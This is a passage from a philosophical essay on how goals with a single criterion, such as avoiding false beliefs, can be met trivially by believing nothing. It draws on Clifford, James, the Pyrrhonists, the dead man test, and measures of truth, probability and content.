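# Single-criterion goals and their trivial solutions: why "never believe a falsehood" can be met by believing nothing

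## What it is for a goal to be met trivially

A person who believes nothing never believes a falsehood. Believing a proposition means taking it to be true, and disbelieving it means taking it to be false, so either attitude can be mistaken. Someone who takes neither attitude towards anything makes no mistakes of this kind. If the only goal is to avoid false beliefs, that person meets it perfectly, and more reliably than any scientist or historian could. Yet people usually want to avoid false beliefs because they want to understand the world and act sensibly in it, and a person without beliefs can do neither. Believing nothing also meets only one of the two aims that the philosopher William James gave to rational belief, since it avoids error but doesn't achieve belief in the truth. Horowitz opens *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* with this case when she sets out those aims.

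Similar cases occur in forecasting, examinations, document search and factory management, and three terms help describe them. A *criterion* is the one quantity or condition by which people judge success at a goal as stated. The *null option* is doing, saying or believing nothing. A *trivial solution* is an option that meets a criterion perfectly, or nearly so, without serving the criterion's purpose.

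Calling a solution trivial always assumes a view about what the goal was for, and people who agree on the score may still disagree about that. If a museum asks visitors not to touch the exhibits, a visitor who stands still meets the criterion by taking the null option. Her inactivity is not a trivial solution, because the museum gets everything it wanted. In the same way, a person who wanted nothing from belief except freedom from error would have no complaint about believing nothing.

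A criterion is often a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what people really want, as an exam mark stands in for knowledge. But a goal can be met trivially even when its criterion is not a proxy. Avoiding false beliefs is itself something people want, and even if false beliefs could be counted perfectly, believing nothing would still meet the goal of having none. This is one reason to distinguish trivial solutions from Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that become targets.

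### Why producing nothing scores perfectly

Let *x* be an option, let *w* be the way the world happens to be, and let *F(x, w)* be the number of faults in what *x* produces when the world is *w*. For a set of beliefs, *F* is the number of false ones. A count of faults cannot fall below zero, so

*F(x, w)* ≥ 0 for every option *x* and every world *w*.

Now let *n* be the null option. It produces nothing, so it produces nothing faulty, and

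*F(n, w)* = 0 for every world *w*.

It follows that *F(n, w)* ≤ *F(x, w)* for every *x* and *w*. No option does better than the null option in any world, so no fact about the world can count against it. An option that could contain a fault does worse in at least one world. By this criterion, a person who studies a question for ten years and gets everything right does only as well as a person who never studied it and believes nothing about it.

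Uncertainty makes the comparison worse for the student. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Suppose someone holds 100 beliefs, each with a well-judged credence of 0.99. The expected number of false beliefs is the sum of the chances of error, 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the beliefs are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent, so even this careful believer is more likely than not to hold at least one falsehood. Adding a belief never lowers the expected count, and raises it unless the belief is certain. Weighting serious errors more heavily does not change the best score, because a weighted sum over no errors is still zero.

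In the same way, a universal statement such as "All of this person's beliefs are true" is false only if it has a counterexample, which here would be a false belief. A person with no beliefs has no false beliefs, so the statement is true of that person. Logicians call it *vacuously* true.

The argument needs three conditions:

- Only faults count. What someone produces can worsen the score and can never improve it.
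- The null option is available.
- Taking the null option costs nothing.

Together they guarantee that the null option gets a perfect score. Take any one away and the guarantee goes.

Suppose true beliefs raise a person's score and false ones lower it. Someone who believes nothing still scores zero, but other people can now score higher. It is hard to say how much a true belief should add, but even a small amount makes evidence relevant again, because whether to hold a belief now depends on how likely it is to be true.

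Whether a trivial solution is available depends more on the circumstances than on the wording of the goal. A court that must find for one party or the other cannot avoid wrong decisions by declining to decide. Among judges who must decide every case, a count of wrong decisions distinguishes the good from the bad quite well, though the same count would be worthless if they could leave cases undecided.

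An examiner can mark a blank answer as harshly as a wrong one, and then no candidate gains by leaving a blank. A smaller penalty works only in part. If a wrong answer loses one mark and a blank loses a tenth of a mark, candidates still do better to leave a blank whenever their chance of error is above one in ten. The penalty may also lie outside the stated criterion. An office that counts only the errors in its clerks' paperwork will still dismiss a clerk who does no paperwork. Many goals of this form probably do little harm in everyday life because everyone involved understands, without writing it down, that the work has to get done. The difficulty becomes serious when someone treats the stated criterion as the whole goal, as philosophers do when they ask what rational belief aims at.

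### Producing everything, answering the same way, keeping to safe cases

Three other kinds of trivial solution are close relatives of the null option.

A search that returns every document in an archive misses none of the relevant ones. This reverses the reasoning above, because the criterion now counts omissions, and returning everything guarantees the minimum of zero however the archive is arranged. The person searching is no better off than before, since they still have the whole archive to read. Similarly, Horowitz notes that believing everything meets the goal of believing truth. But it also means believing every proposition along with its negation, and therefore a falsehood for each truth. She also points out that caring only about believing truth would not make it rational to have credence 1 in everything, because such credences break the rules of coherence that any rational set of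 credences should obey.

Giving a constant answer works when one answer is nearly always right. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, a clinic that tells everybody they are healthy is right 999 times in a thousand, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado can be right about as often. Unlike the null option, this solution depends on the facts. If the disease spread to half the population, the same clinic would be right only half the time. Even when the disease is rare, the clinic is wrong about everyone who has it, and finding those people is the reason to test.

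Narrowing the domain means dropping difficult cases until only safe ones remain. A surgeon whose hospital counts only deaths on the operating table can turn away every seriously ill patient. This works because the total is a sum of expected faults, so removing the riskiest item always lowers it. If the surgeon keeps narrowing, the result is the null option, operating on no one. Until then, the narrowing is harder to notice because the surgeon is visibly at work.

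Percentage scores easily hide this kind of narrowing. Athabasca University's *Precision Teaching*, a guide to measuring classroom performance, describes two pupils, David and Paul, who both get 100 per cent of their mathematics problems right. David has solved ten problems in the time allowed and Paul only three, perhaps because Paul first looked up the model solutions in his textbook. The guide's remedy is to count responses per minute, which gives a pupil who attempts nothing the worst possible score, zero.

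### Why the number of criteria is not the cause

A goal can be met trivially because of the form of its demand, not simply because it has only one criterion. "Believe no falsehood" requires that nothing bad be among the things produced, so the null option satisfies it. "Find a proof of this theorem" is also a single criterion, but a mathematician who writes nothing fails it because it requires producing something good.

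Adding criteria does not necessarily rule out a trivial solution. Suppose a person resolves to believe no falsehood, to hold no two beliefs that contradict each other, and to believe nothing without evidence. Each is a respectable intellectual standard, but someone who believes nothing satisfies all three. An added criterion removes the trivial solution only if that solution does badly on it. For example, someone who believes nothing could not fulfill a resolution to find out who won the last election.

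### The idle agent and the dead man

We can therefore check any proposed goal by asking how an idle agent would score. If it would score perfectly, either inactivity really does serve the purpose, as in the museum, or the stated goal leaves something out.

Behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how behaviour depends on its surroundings and consequences, has long had a rule of this kind, called the *dead man test*. Athabasca University gives its wording as "If a dead man can do it, then it ain't behavior." Ogden Lindsley, an American psychologist and former student of B. F. Skinner, devised the test. He also founded Precision Teaching, in which teachers base their decisions on charts of how often a pupil does a particular thing. *From technical jargon to plain English for application* (Lindsley, 1991) explains that developing Precision Teaching meant translating technical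 language into plain words, acronyms and simple tests that people could use in practice.

The purpose was to help teachers choose things they could observe and count. A teacher might set "not swearing" or "sitting quietly" as a pupil's task, but a dead man can do both, and there is no act to record. The guide advises teachers to restate such tasks as acts they can count, such as swearing or speaking out loud.

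That repair solves the problem of measurement but not the problem of goals. If the teacher counts instances of swearing, the goal is presumably to reduce the count, and a dead man's count is zero. The original test distinguishes behaviour from the absence of behaviour. To use it on goals, one has to apply it to the result that would count as success as well as to the behaviour being measured.

Aubrey Daniels, who advises businesses on behaviour at work, applies it in that way. His version in *Ask Aubrey* is "If a dead man can do it perfectly, it won't solve your problem." He had written in a magazine article that a corpse could achieve fewer errors, perfect attendance or a million hours without an accident. A reader objected that accident-free hours are an important measure on a construction site, and that reducing errors saves engineering firms a lot of money.

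In reply, Daniels separates a person's errors from those of a machine or process. A person who produces nothing makes no errors, but a machine that is turning out defective parts goes on doing so until somebody finds and corrects the cause, which a dead man cannot do. The machine's faults are not faults in what the engineer produces, so the engineer's null option leaves them in place and the first condition fails. This answer is convincing for machines but does not deal with the construction site, where the better reply is that the null option is not available. A builder with a contract to finish cannot avoid accidents by not building, so a long run without accidents is some evidence of how the site is managed, provided that the work has gone ahead at its normal pace.

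The check requires no experiment, because the idle agent's score follows from the wording of the criterion. Critchfield (2024), in *A Thought for the Scary Season #3*, recalls publishing a satirical paper that claimed to give the dead man test empirical support by observing Egyptian mummies for signs of behaviour. Several colleagues, apparently in earnest, wrote to thank him for enlightening them and to confess that they had accepted the test without experimental proof, though the test needs no such proof and the mummies' stillness did not provide any.

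Checking how an idle agent would score does not catch every trivial solution. An idle search engine returns no documents and so misses every relevant one, which makes the goal of missing nothing look sound. But an engine that returns every document meets that goal trivially. Similarly, asking how an agent would score by giving the same answer in every case can reveal goals that a constant answer meets. None of these agents needs to know anything about the case in front of it, so a good score from any of them is a reason to suspect the goal.

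Behaviour analysts Keith Allen and Raymond Miltenberger also objected that the test can dismiss a real achievement because a dead man could do the same. Their 1991 article in The ABA Newsletter, the bulletin of the Association for Behavior Analysis, had a title that proposed burying the test. They granted that it helps students avoid mistakes such as trying to "reinforce dry pants" in a toilet-training programme. But they argued that it gives the wrong result for a driver who holds the wheel still on a straight road, for a person thinking silently, and for children who have learned to lie still and quiet during dental treatment. Allen had a stake in the last example because he had co-written the study of those children, and its interpretation was in dispute. Their point still holds. Although a corpse would lie just as still, a frightened child who keeps still in the dentist's chair is doing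 something difficult that the dentist needs done.

If an idle agent gets a perfect score, the criterion does not distinguish inactivity from accomplishment, though others with the same score may have been active. For example, *suspension of judgement* is the state of neither believing nor disbelieving a proposition that one has considered. A juror who has heard all the evidence and still cannot say whether the defendant was at the scene has suspended judgement. A stone has not, because it has considered nothing, but both the juror and the stone have zero false beliefs about where the defendant was.

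## Avoiding error by believing nothing

The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always morally wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. His main example is a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows the ship was not well built and has often needed repairs, and he suspects he ought to have it overhauled, which would be expensive. He talks himself out of the worry by recalling how many voyages it has survived and by trusting Providence to protect so many families. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

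Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths because he reached his belief "by stifling his doubts" instead of investigating. Clifford says the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, on this voyage and many others, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralized version of evidentialism, the view that what a person ought to believe depends on the evidence. Clifford applies the rule even to trivial beliefs because he thinks that each careless belief makes a person more credulous, and that a credulous society loses the habit of testing things.

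Clifford condemns the shipowner even in the version where the ship arrives and the owner's belief is true. His criterion is therefore whether a person has sufficient evidence for their beliefs, not how many of those beliefs are false. A person who believes nothing meets this criterion just as easily, because they have no beliefs that lack evidence. Clifford even recommends withholding belief in some cases. He imagines a man too busy for the study he would need to judge certain questions, and replies, "Then he should have no time to believe."

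### James's two laws

William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) by arguing that the duties to know the truth and to avoid error, which philosophers tended to treat as one, are "two separable laws". For example, a detective who learns that the cook committed the murder is freed from the false belief that the butler did it. But if she merely stops suspecting the butler, she has not learned who did it. She may turn to the gardener, who is equally innocent, or she may end up with no belief about the murderer at all.

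Believing nothing trivially satisfies the law against error, and believing everything trivially satisfies the law of truth. Nobody could believe everything, but Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, describes a man called Fred who comes as close as a listener can by believing whatever anyone tells him. Fred accepts every truth he is offered, along with every lie. Patrizio contrasts him with a hearer who accepts a statement only after establishing that there is no chance the speaker is lying or mistaken. People can hardly ever establish that, so this hearer would learn almost nothing from others. Patrizio regards Fred as gullible and the other hearer's policy as equally objectionable because it is cynical.

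James thought that choosing between the laws "believe truth" and "shun error" was partly a matter of temperament. He says that people who would rather go without belief forever than believe a lie are showing their private horror of being duped. He compares their advice to a general telling his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. The comparison is fair only if there is something to win. A general with no war to fight would be right to keep his troops in barracks, and someone who sees no value in true belief will not think James has exposed a mistake.

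### Whether Clifford told people to believe nothing

James took Clifford to be telling people to keep their minds in suspense forever rather than risk believing lies. Hookway (2011), in *James's Epistemology and the Will to Believe*, similarly reads Clifford as apparently giving avoiding error absolute priority over gaining truth. If that were Clifford's position, no gain in truth could make up for even a tiny chance of error, and people could believe only what could not possibly be false.

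Clifford allows much more than that. He denies that his rule would turn everyone into "universal sceptics", and he accepts several kinds of belief that could turn out to be false. One is a burnt child's belief that fire will burn again today, since even this goes beyond the child's experience. Another is that there is hydrogen in the sun, which he accepts because sunlight seen through a spectroscope shows the same bright lines that hydrogen gives in the laboratory. He allows belief in historical events such as the siege of Syracuse, based on old manuscripts, although he admits that such inferences are less exact than those of physics. He also allows people to believe what someone tells them if they have reasonable grounds for thinking that the speaker is honest and knows the matter.

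Some evidence supports a stricter reading. Hookway reports that the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen took Clifford's "sufficient" evidence to mean conclusive evidence. Clifford also describes the kind of inference that gives a right to believe as "practically demonstrative", and he requires it to show that nature could not be uniform unless the conclusion were true. But he denies that anyone has a right to believe that nature is absolutely uniform. People may only assume that it is uniform enough for their purposes. His strictest inferences therefore rest on an assumption that he does not regard as certain, so "conclusive" is too strong for them.

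He also separates belief from action. He writes that in many cases people have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because acting and observing the results is how they get better evidence. On this view, a doctor could try a promising treatment without believing that it works, and come to believe in it after seeing patients recover.

Clifford therefore gives avoiding error a very high weight, but does not make it the only consideration. Believing nothing still satisfies his rule, because the rule forbids some beliefs and requires none. This would be true even if the standard of sufficient evidence were lower. Elsewhere in the essay, however, Clifford thinks that everyone has a duty to question and test what they have inherited from earlier generations, and to help enlarge it for later ones. Someone who neither believed nor investigated anything would fail in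 that duty while following the rule. James's criticism is therefore good against the rule alone but weaker against Clifford's whole view. Hookway suggests replacing James's two laws with two values whose weights vary with the circumstances, and on that approach James and Clifford disagree mainly about the weights.

### What the Pyrrhonists wanted from suspension

James addresses his argument to people who want the truth. Early in the lecture he resolves to assume that truth exists and that human minds can reach it, and he breaks with any sceptic who will not assume this. The Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics named after the Greek philosopher Pyrrho, do not make this assumption, so they defend believing nothing more firmly than Clifford does. The best surviving account of their practice is *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE.

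Sextus describes scepticism as an ability, not a doctrine. Given an argument for some claim, the sceptic finds an opposing argument that seems just as convincing. If someone infers from the order of the heavens that providence governs the world, the sceptic replies that good people often fare badly and bad people well. If he can't refute a theory, he points out that the theory itself was once unknown, so there may be an equally good argument for the opposite that nobody has found yet. He can also ask what supports a claim, and then what supports the support. The answers must go on forever, go round in a circle or stop at something the speaker merely assumes. He can neither affirm nor deny the claim when the two sides are evenly balanced, so he suspends judgement.

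The Pyrrhonists' suspension of judgement is hard work to reach, because it requires considering both sides of a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) gives the example of President Obama, who neither believes nor disbelieves that the mother of the entry's author is called Judith. He isn't a sceptic about her name, because he has never considered it. Someone who hears one argument for a claim, notices that it is invalid and drops the subject also has no belief either way, but they haven't suspended judgement in the Pyrrhonists' sense, because they have not yet looked at any reason to think the claim false.

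The Pyrrhonists aimed at tranquillity. Sextus says that contradictions in things troubled the people who became sceptics, and that they began inquiring in the hope that knowing which side was true would calm them. They could not decide, so they suspended judgement, and became calm anyway. He compares them to the painter Apelles, who failed to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, gave up and threw his sponge at the picture, producing the effect of foam by accident. Having fewer opinions might help, he explains, because people who think that certain things are good by nature suffer when they lack them and fear losing them when they have them. Sceptics still feel cold and thirst, but not the further distress of believing that these are bad by nature.

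If the purpose is tranquillity, suspending judgement is not a trivial solution as long as it works, because the Pyrrhonist gets what he wanted. Critics have questioned whether it does work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Sextus reports an objection from Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, that a sceptic could settle down only if he were satisfied that no answer was coming. That looks like a belief, and Sextus disclaims it when he says that sceptics are still searching. But people often stop fretting over an open question without deciding that it has no answer, so Burnyeat's objection depends on a psychological claim that may not hold for everyone. Gisela Striker, another scholar of ancient philosophy, objects that real peace of mind includes the thought that one has, or can easily get, the good things one needs. A Pyrrhonist cannot think this, because he has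 no opinion about which things are good.

### Whether a person without beliefs can act

Critics in antiquity complained that nobody could live without beliefs. Scholars call this the apraxia charge, from a Greek word for inaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* notes that even eating, or leaving a room without walking into a wall, may require beliefs.

Sextus grants that sceptics "cannot remain wholly inactive" and says that they act by following appearances. The sceptic admits that honey appears sweet and leaves open only whether it is sweet in its own nature. Appearances guide him in four ways. He perceives and thinks as human beings naturally do. Hunger leads him to food, and thirst to drink. He follows the laws and customs of his community, including its piety, and he practises whatever craft he has learned.

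How good this reply is depends on what following an appearance involves, and scholars disagree about that. According to Michael Frede, Sextus's sceptic has many ordinary beliefs, such as that it is day, and lacks only those that people reach by weighing reasons. The Stanford entry on Sextus favours this reading because Sextus borrows his terms from the Stoics, for whom assenting to an impression meant judging it to be true. Frede's sceptic can act, but he can also be mistaken about whether it is day, so he no longer avoids error by believing nothing.

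Burnyeat and Jonathan Barnes hold that the sceptic has no beliefs. According to Barnes, a sceptic who remarks that a tower seems round is doing something like saying "ouch", which expresses a state without asserting anything. Hunger alone makes him eat, as it does an animal, and custom alone keeps him on the right-hand side of the road, without any belief about what the custom is. Gail Fine and Casey Perin hold that he has beliefs only about how things seem to him. On either reading he runs little or no risk of false belief, since people are seldom wrong about how honey tastes to them.

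Even if someone could live in this way, appearances could still mislead him. A sceptic who crosses a rotten bridge because it appears sound will fall into the river, even if he has no beliefs about the bridge. Clifford's shipowner could have sent his ship to sea because it appeared seaworthy, without forming any belief, and the passengers would still have drowned. One reason people want to avoid false beliefs is that they act on them, and the sceptic runs the same practical risks when he acts on appearances. Striker thinks that whether to call the states that guide his actions "beliefs" is a matter of terminology. If she is right, his freedom from false belief may depend a good deal on how we use the word "belief".

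### If falsehood is bad but truth is not good

Believing nothing can also be defended without appealing to peace of mind. In *The Good and the True (or the Bad and the False)*, Whiting defends the principle that, for any proposition, it is bad to believe it if and only if it is false. He rejects the principle that it is good to believe any proposition if and only if it is true, although philosophers often assume that true belief must be good if false belief is bad. His reason is that some truths, such as the length of a particular hair, do not seem worth believing. Both principles concern the value a belief has regardless of its subject, and other considerations can outweigh that value. A false belief that one is likely to get a job is bad in this respect, but it may be good overall if the confidence it brings helps one to get the job.

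Whiting argues that familiar reasons for valuing truth show only that believing falsehoods is bad. The philosopher Michael Lynch had argued that people value believing the truth because nobody likes to be wrong. Whiting replies that a runner may dislike not winning marathons because it embarrasses her, yet not like winning them either, because the attention embarrasses her just as much. Lynch also argued that truth must be good because a true belief is a correct one. Whiting responds that "correct" often means only "not deficient". Someone who fills in a form correctly has avoided filling it in badly, but it would be odd to praise her for doing it well.

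Whiting's other evidence comes from preferences. He says people would surely prefer holding neither a true belief nor a false one to holding one of each. But someone who thought truth good and falsehood twice as bad would make the same choice, so the preference doesn't show that true belief has no value. Better evidence for his view is that people would decline an offer to fill their heads with trivial truths but accept an offer to remove their trivial falsehoods. Some might decline just to avoid the clutter, but Whiting asks readers to imagine that believing one more piece of trivia has no downside, and he still sees nothing good in it.

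Whiting notices that a person who disvalues falsehood "might forgo believing altogether." He also notes that rules for belief derived from his principle would apparently prohibit or permit beliefs but never require any. Clifford's rule has the same form. If Whiting is right, believing nothing is not a fault as far as truth and falsehood alone are concerned, because the person holds no bad beliefs and misses nothing that is good simply because it is true. But Whiting accepts that a true belief is often good because of its subject. A farmer with no opinion about whether the wheat needs harvesting may lose the crop. Believing nothing would then be a fault because it leaves a person ignorant of things that matter. That is a serious fault in almost any human life, though it gives no reason to collect truths for their own sake.

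### What it costs to leave a question open

James claims that deciding to leave a question open carries "the same risk of losing the truth" as answering yes or no. His claim concerns what he calls genuine options, when evidence and reasoning cannot settle them. An option is genuine when both answers seem possible to the person choosing, the stakes are high, and the choice is unavoidable.

Taken literally, "the same risk" understates the risk of suspending judgement. Someone who believes a claim misses the truth only if the claim is false, but someone who suspends judgement is certain to miss it for as long as she does so, because either the claim or its denial is true and she believes neither. She is certain not to be wrong, though, and she may find out the answer later. How much she loses by suspending judgement therefore depends largely on whether the question can wait.

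James thought that most questions can wait. Having a theory of X-rays made no difference to most of his audience, and he calls sceptical balance "absolutely wise" in such cases for anyone who wants to escape mistakes. He makes an exception for people engaged in discovery, because he thinks that an investigator with no interest in the result makes a poor observer. Judges can't wait, since they have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. He also describes a man who puts off proposing marriage indefinitely because he is not perfectly sure that the woman will prove an angel. The man loses her just as surely as if he had married someone else. James thinks that religious belief is similar, because if the religious hypothesis is true, the person who suspends judgement loses the same benefit as the person who denies it.

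His argument depends more on this comparison with denial than on the idea of a forced choice. Any question becomes forced if one words it as "believe this or don't", since those are the only possibilities. The drawback of suspending judgment is that it sometimes forfeits everything that disbelief would, though with X-rays most people forfeit nothing either way.

Waiting can also prevent the evidence from ever arriving. James gives the example of wondering whether another person likes you. If you stay aloof until you have proof, the liking will probably never develop, but if you trust that it is there and act warmly, it may. Clifford, who allows action on probabilities, could reply that you can be warm towards a stranger on the chance of friendship without believing that the stranger already likes you. James might not have seen much difference, since he thought that any willingness to act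 involves some tendency to believe. His argument is strongest where the belief itself helps bring about the result, as with Hookway's example of a job candidate who will perform better at interview if she believes that she will succeed. Even so, her reason for believing is that she wants the job, and the law of truth does not by itself require her to be confident.

James describes leaving a question open as a decision. This fits the juror, who chose to go without the truth, but not President Obama, who also lacks the truth about the name of the author's mother but never decided to leave that question open. The difference affects attempts to limit the value of truth to questions that people actually consider. Whiting attributes this restriction to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood and rejects it, arguing that if true belief on a question is worthless, considering the question cannot make it valuable.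 The restriction also allows another trivial solution. If people must believe the truth about every question they consider, the juror who suspends judgement fails to do so, but someone who never considers any question complies perfectly. Clifford's duty of inquiry rules that out, though a duty to inquire does not settle which questions a person should take up.

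## Truth ratios, probability and content

Counting false beliefs favours people who believe nothing. Judging people by the share of their beliefs that are true avoids this, because someone with no beliefs gets no score (zero divided by zero is undefined), but one safe belief is still enough for a perfect score. A person who believes only that two and two make four scores 100 per cent, while a historian with 10,000 beliefs about the French Revolution, 9,700 of them true, scores 97 per cent. If the historian acquires a hundred more beliefs and ninety of them are true, her score falls slightly, although she has ninety more true beliefs than before.

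In *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, Treanor quotes a story by the philosopher Wayne Riggs about a company that wants to sell many working widgets and no defective ones. One inspector, Mr Nervous, lets only one widget leave his factory in a year, and it works. Another, Ms Careless, lets out 100,000, of which 10,000 are defective. Riggs thinks that which inspector did better depends on how much weight the company gives each goal, and that the same is true when comparing people who believe little with people who believe a great deal.

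Epistemologists call this the difference between reliability and power. Alvin Goldman, in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), measured the reliability of a way of forming beliefs by the proportion of true beliefs it produces, and its power by how well it gives people true answers to their questions. Hartry Field used the same terms in 2000, and Horowitz suggests that they are closely related to James's two laws. The person with one belief about arithmetic is perfectly reliable and has almost no power. Field thought that people could reasonably differ a little over how much reliability to give up for power, and that nobody should therefore make very strong claims for their own balance. Because he allowed only for slight differences, his view doesn't support someone who wants reliability alone.

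### Counting truths

If power means having many true beliefs, believing everything maximises it. Collecting trivial truths does nearly as well and avoids the falsehoods. Treanor quotes several philosophers' examples of such truths. Goldman asks what the 323rd entry in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas is. Ernest Sosa imagines recording the distance and direction between grains of sand in a cubic foot of the Sahara. Philip Kitcher points out that anyone with one true statement can make endless others by adding "or" and any other statement.

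Kitcher's method is the most damaging because it needs no research. Someone who believes that snow is white can also believe that snow is white or Napoleon was Dutch, that snow is white or the moon is hollow, and so on. Each of these is true if snow is white, whatever comes after the "or". The believer can therefore add as many true beliefs as he likes, with no risk of error beyond the risk he took with the first one. All his beliefs are then true and he has a great many of them, so requiring both reliability and power does not help if power is the number of true beliefs. Goldman's version, which requires answers to people's questions, handles this case better, because "snow is white or Napoleon was Dutch" would not satisfy anyone who wanted to know Napoleon's nationality.

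Treanor argues that the mistake is to count truths. There are at least as many truths as real numbers, so no finite set of beliefs makes up a meaningful fraction of them, and learning something new does not reduce how many remain. Comparing two people's totals can also fail. One person might believe, of every point on a one-inch line, that it is a point. Another might believe the same about a different one-inch line and also believe everything in an error-free *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The second person has clearly learned more, but both have the same infinite number of true beliefs.

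Treanor expects some readers to distrust arguments about infinite sets, so he also argues from ordinary sentences. "Mark is a bachelor" conveys more than "Jane is female", because it means that Mark is adult, male and unmarried. If we count it as three truths, we also have to decide how many truths "it is raining" contains. If the answer is one, then "there is precipitation", which conveys less, would have to be less than one truth. Treanor concludes that beliefs differ in how much of the world they represent and that there is no basic unit in which to count them.

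### Whether truth is one goal or two

Treanor proposes replacing the count with a single measure of how closely a person's picture of the world resembles the world. He imagines a competition in which robots must copy a cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador. One robot makes something like a deflating football. Another makes a mountain of the wrong rock, with mayonnaise in place of the ice and water in place of the air. A third makes a nearly perfect copy that is a millimetre too short. Each object shares infinitely many properties with the original and lacks infinitely many others, yet anyone can see which robot should win. Treanor then has the robots form beliefs about the mountain instead of building copies, and argues that we should judge those beliefs in the same way.

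On this view, James was wrong to treat gaining truth and avoiding error as two separate laws. A robot copying a mountain has one goal, to make its copy like the mountain, and avoiding differences is part of that goal. Similarly, true beliefs make our picture of the world more like the world and false ones make it less like it, so gaining truth and avoiding error serve the same end. Treanor thinks truth can therefore be the foundation for judging beliefs, because we need no further value to weigh the two against each other.

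The proposal deals well with Kitcher's method, since adding "or Napoleon was Dutch" to a belief about snow does not improve anyone's picture of the world. But the proposal does not exclude all dull information. A survey of Sosa's sand would give someone a more accurate picture of that part of the Sahara, and copying Chimborazo consists largely of getting such details right. That may be acceptable, because a detail can be true and informative without being interesting.

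Treanor's claim to have restored a single goal is less secure. Suppose a robot is 60 per cent confident that the rock is igneous and can leave that part of its picture blank. To decide, it needs to know how much resemblance it would gain if right and lose if wrong. This is the choice between James's laws again, though both amounts are now on one scale. Treanor can answer that the nature of resemblance fixes the two amounts, so they are not a matter of taste. But he admits that philosophers have no good theory of what resemblance is. Until they have one, his account can't be used to decide whether a cautious person or a bold one is right.

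### Why "believe all and only truths" is hard to state

Another way to combine James's laws is to require people to believe every truth and nothing else. Believing nothing violates this requirement, and so does believing everything. Nobody could meet it, but many epistemologists treat it as the ideal that rational people try to approach. Carr argues in *Should You Believe the Truth?* that it fails even as an ideal for a being with unlimited powers, because each way of making it precise has unacceptable results.

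Suppose the goal of believing the truth means that you should believe whatever is true. If the number of coins in your pocket is even and you have no opinion about it, then it is true both that the number is even and that you don't believe it is. If you came to believe both, the second belief would be false, because you would now believe the number is even. The demand to believe whatever is true would therefore require you to believe a falsehood.

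Suppose instead that it means you should be omniscient, that is, believe all and only what is true in your own situation. An omniscient person believes that she is omniscient, so you ought to believe that you are omniscient, although this is false. This reading also fails to require ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that there are cats, because someone could be omniscient in a world without cats.

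Carr then considers a rule requiring you to believe what you would believe if you were omniscient and the world were otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. You would then know how to cure cancer, and you would correctly believe either that you were letting people die by keeping the cure to yourself or that you were about to make it public. Presumably neither is true of you now, yet the rule would require you to believe one of them.

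Two of the readings Carr considers fail because they are trivial. In the first, the ideal situations are those in which you are omniscient and every other fact compatible with omniscience stays the same. Carr shows that no situation fits this description. It is therefore vacuously true that you believe all and only truths in every ideal situation, but also that you believe all and only falsehoods in every ideal situation, so this reading supports the opposite norm equally. In the second, you should have the most accurate beliefs compatible with the world being exactly as it is. The way the world is includes what you believe, so the only beliefs compatible with it are the ones you already have, and everyone complies however mistaken they are.

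Carr also considers the weaker demand to have no false beliefs, which the philosopher Thomas Raleigh defended in 2013. She concludes that this demand would make all belief irrational, because no set of beliefs can do better than believing nothing when only false beliefs count.

All of Carr's objections to the stronger demand involve beliefs that are at least partly about one's own beliefs. She argues that the demand can't simply exempt such beliefs, because no clear boundary separates them from the rest. Whether a person is secretive or generous, for example, depends partly on what that person believes. She does not deny that true beliefs are better than false ones, but concludes that their value does not create a duty to have all of them. Even a sound version of the demand would not settle the dispute about the two inspectors, because both fall short of perfection and we would still have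 to decide which is nearer to it.

### High probability and high content

Judging beliefs by their probability takes evidence into account, but it still favors less informative answers. Suppose an archivist knows that exactly one of three people wrote an unsigned letter. On her evidence, the probability is 0.6 that Anna wrote it, 0.3 that Bruno did and 0.1 that Clara did. "Anna or Bruno" therefore has a probability of 0.9. If she wants the answer most likely to be true, she will choose "Anna, Bruno or Clara", which has a probability of 1 but which she already knew before she looked at any evidence.

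Weakening an answer never lowers its probability. If one statement logically implies another, the second is true whenever the first is, so it is at least as probable. The safest statement is a tautology, such as "Anna wrote the letter or she did not", which cannot be false but gives no information about whether she wrote it. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, concludes that an inquirer who cared only about avoiding error would never go beyond what she already fully believed.

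Requiring only high probability, rather than the highest, still allows tautologies and can lead to contradiction. If the three candidates were equally likely, each would have a two-thirds chance of not being the author. An archivist who believed everything with a probability above 0.65 would believe that Anna did not write the letter, that Bruno did not and that Clara did not, while knowing that one of them did. Levi notes that with *n* possibilities the threshold must exceed (*n* − 1)/*n* to prevent this in general, which is 0.999 for a thousand candidates.

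Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, concluded that scientists should not be aiming at high probability. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) and later works he argued that they want theories with a lot of *content*, which means theories that rule out a lot. One of his measures of content is

content(*A*) = 1 − *P*(*A*),

where *P*(*A*) is the probability of the statement *A*. On this measure a tautology has no content, "Anna or Bruno" has 0.1 and "Anna" has 0.4. Anything that makes a statement say more makes it less likely to be true, or at best leaves its probability unchanged.

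Maximizing content alone also has a trivial solution. A contradiction has probability 0 and therefore content 1, the highest possible. Levi objects to any view that makes informativeness the only aim of inquiry, because inquirers would then do best by contradicting themselves. Popper avoided this problem by asking scientists to propose bold theories and then try hard to refute them. A contradiction would be refuted at the first attempt.

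### Popper's definition of closeness to the truth

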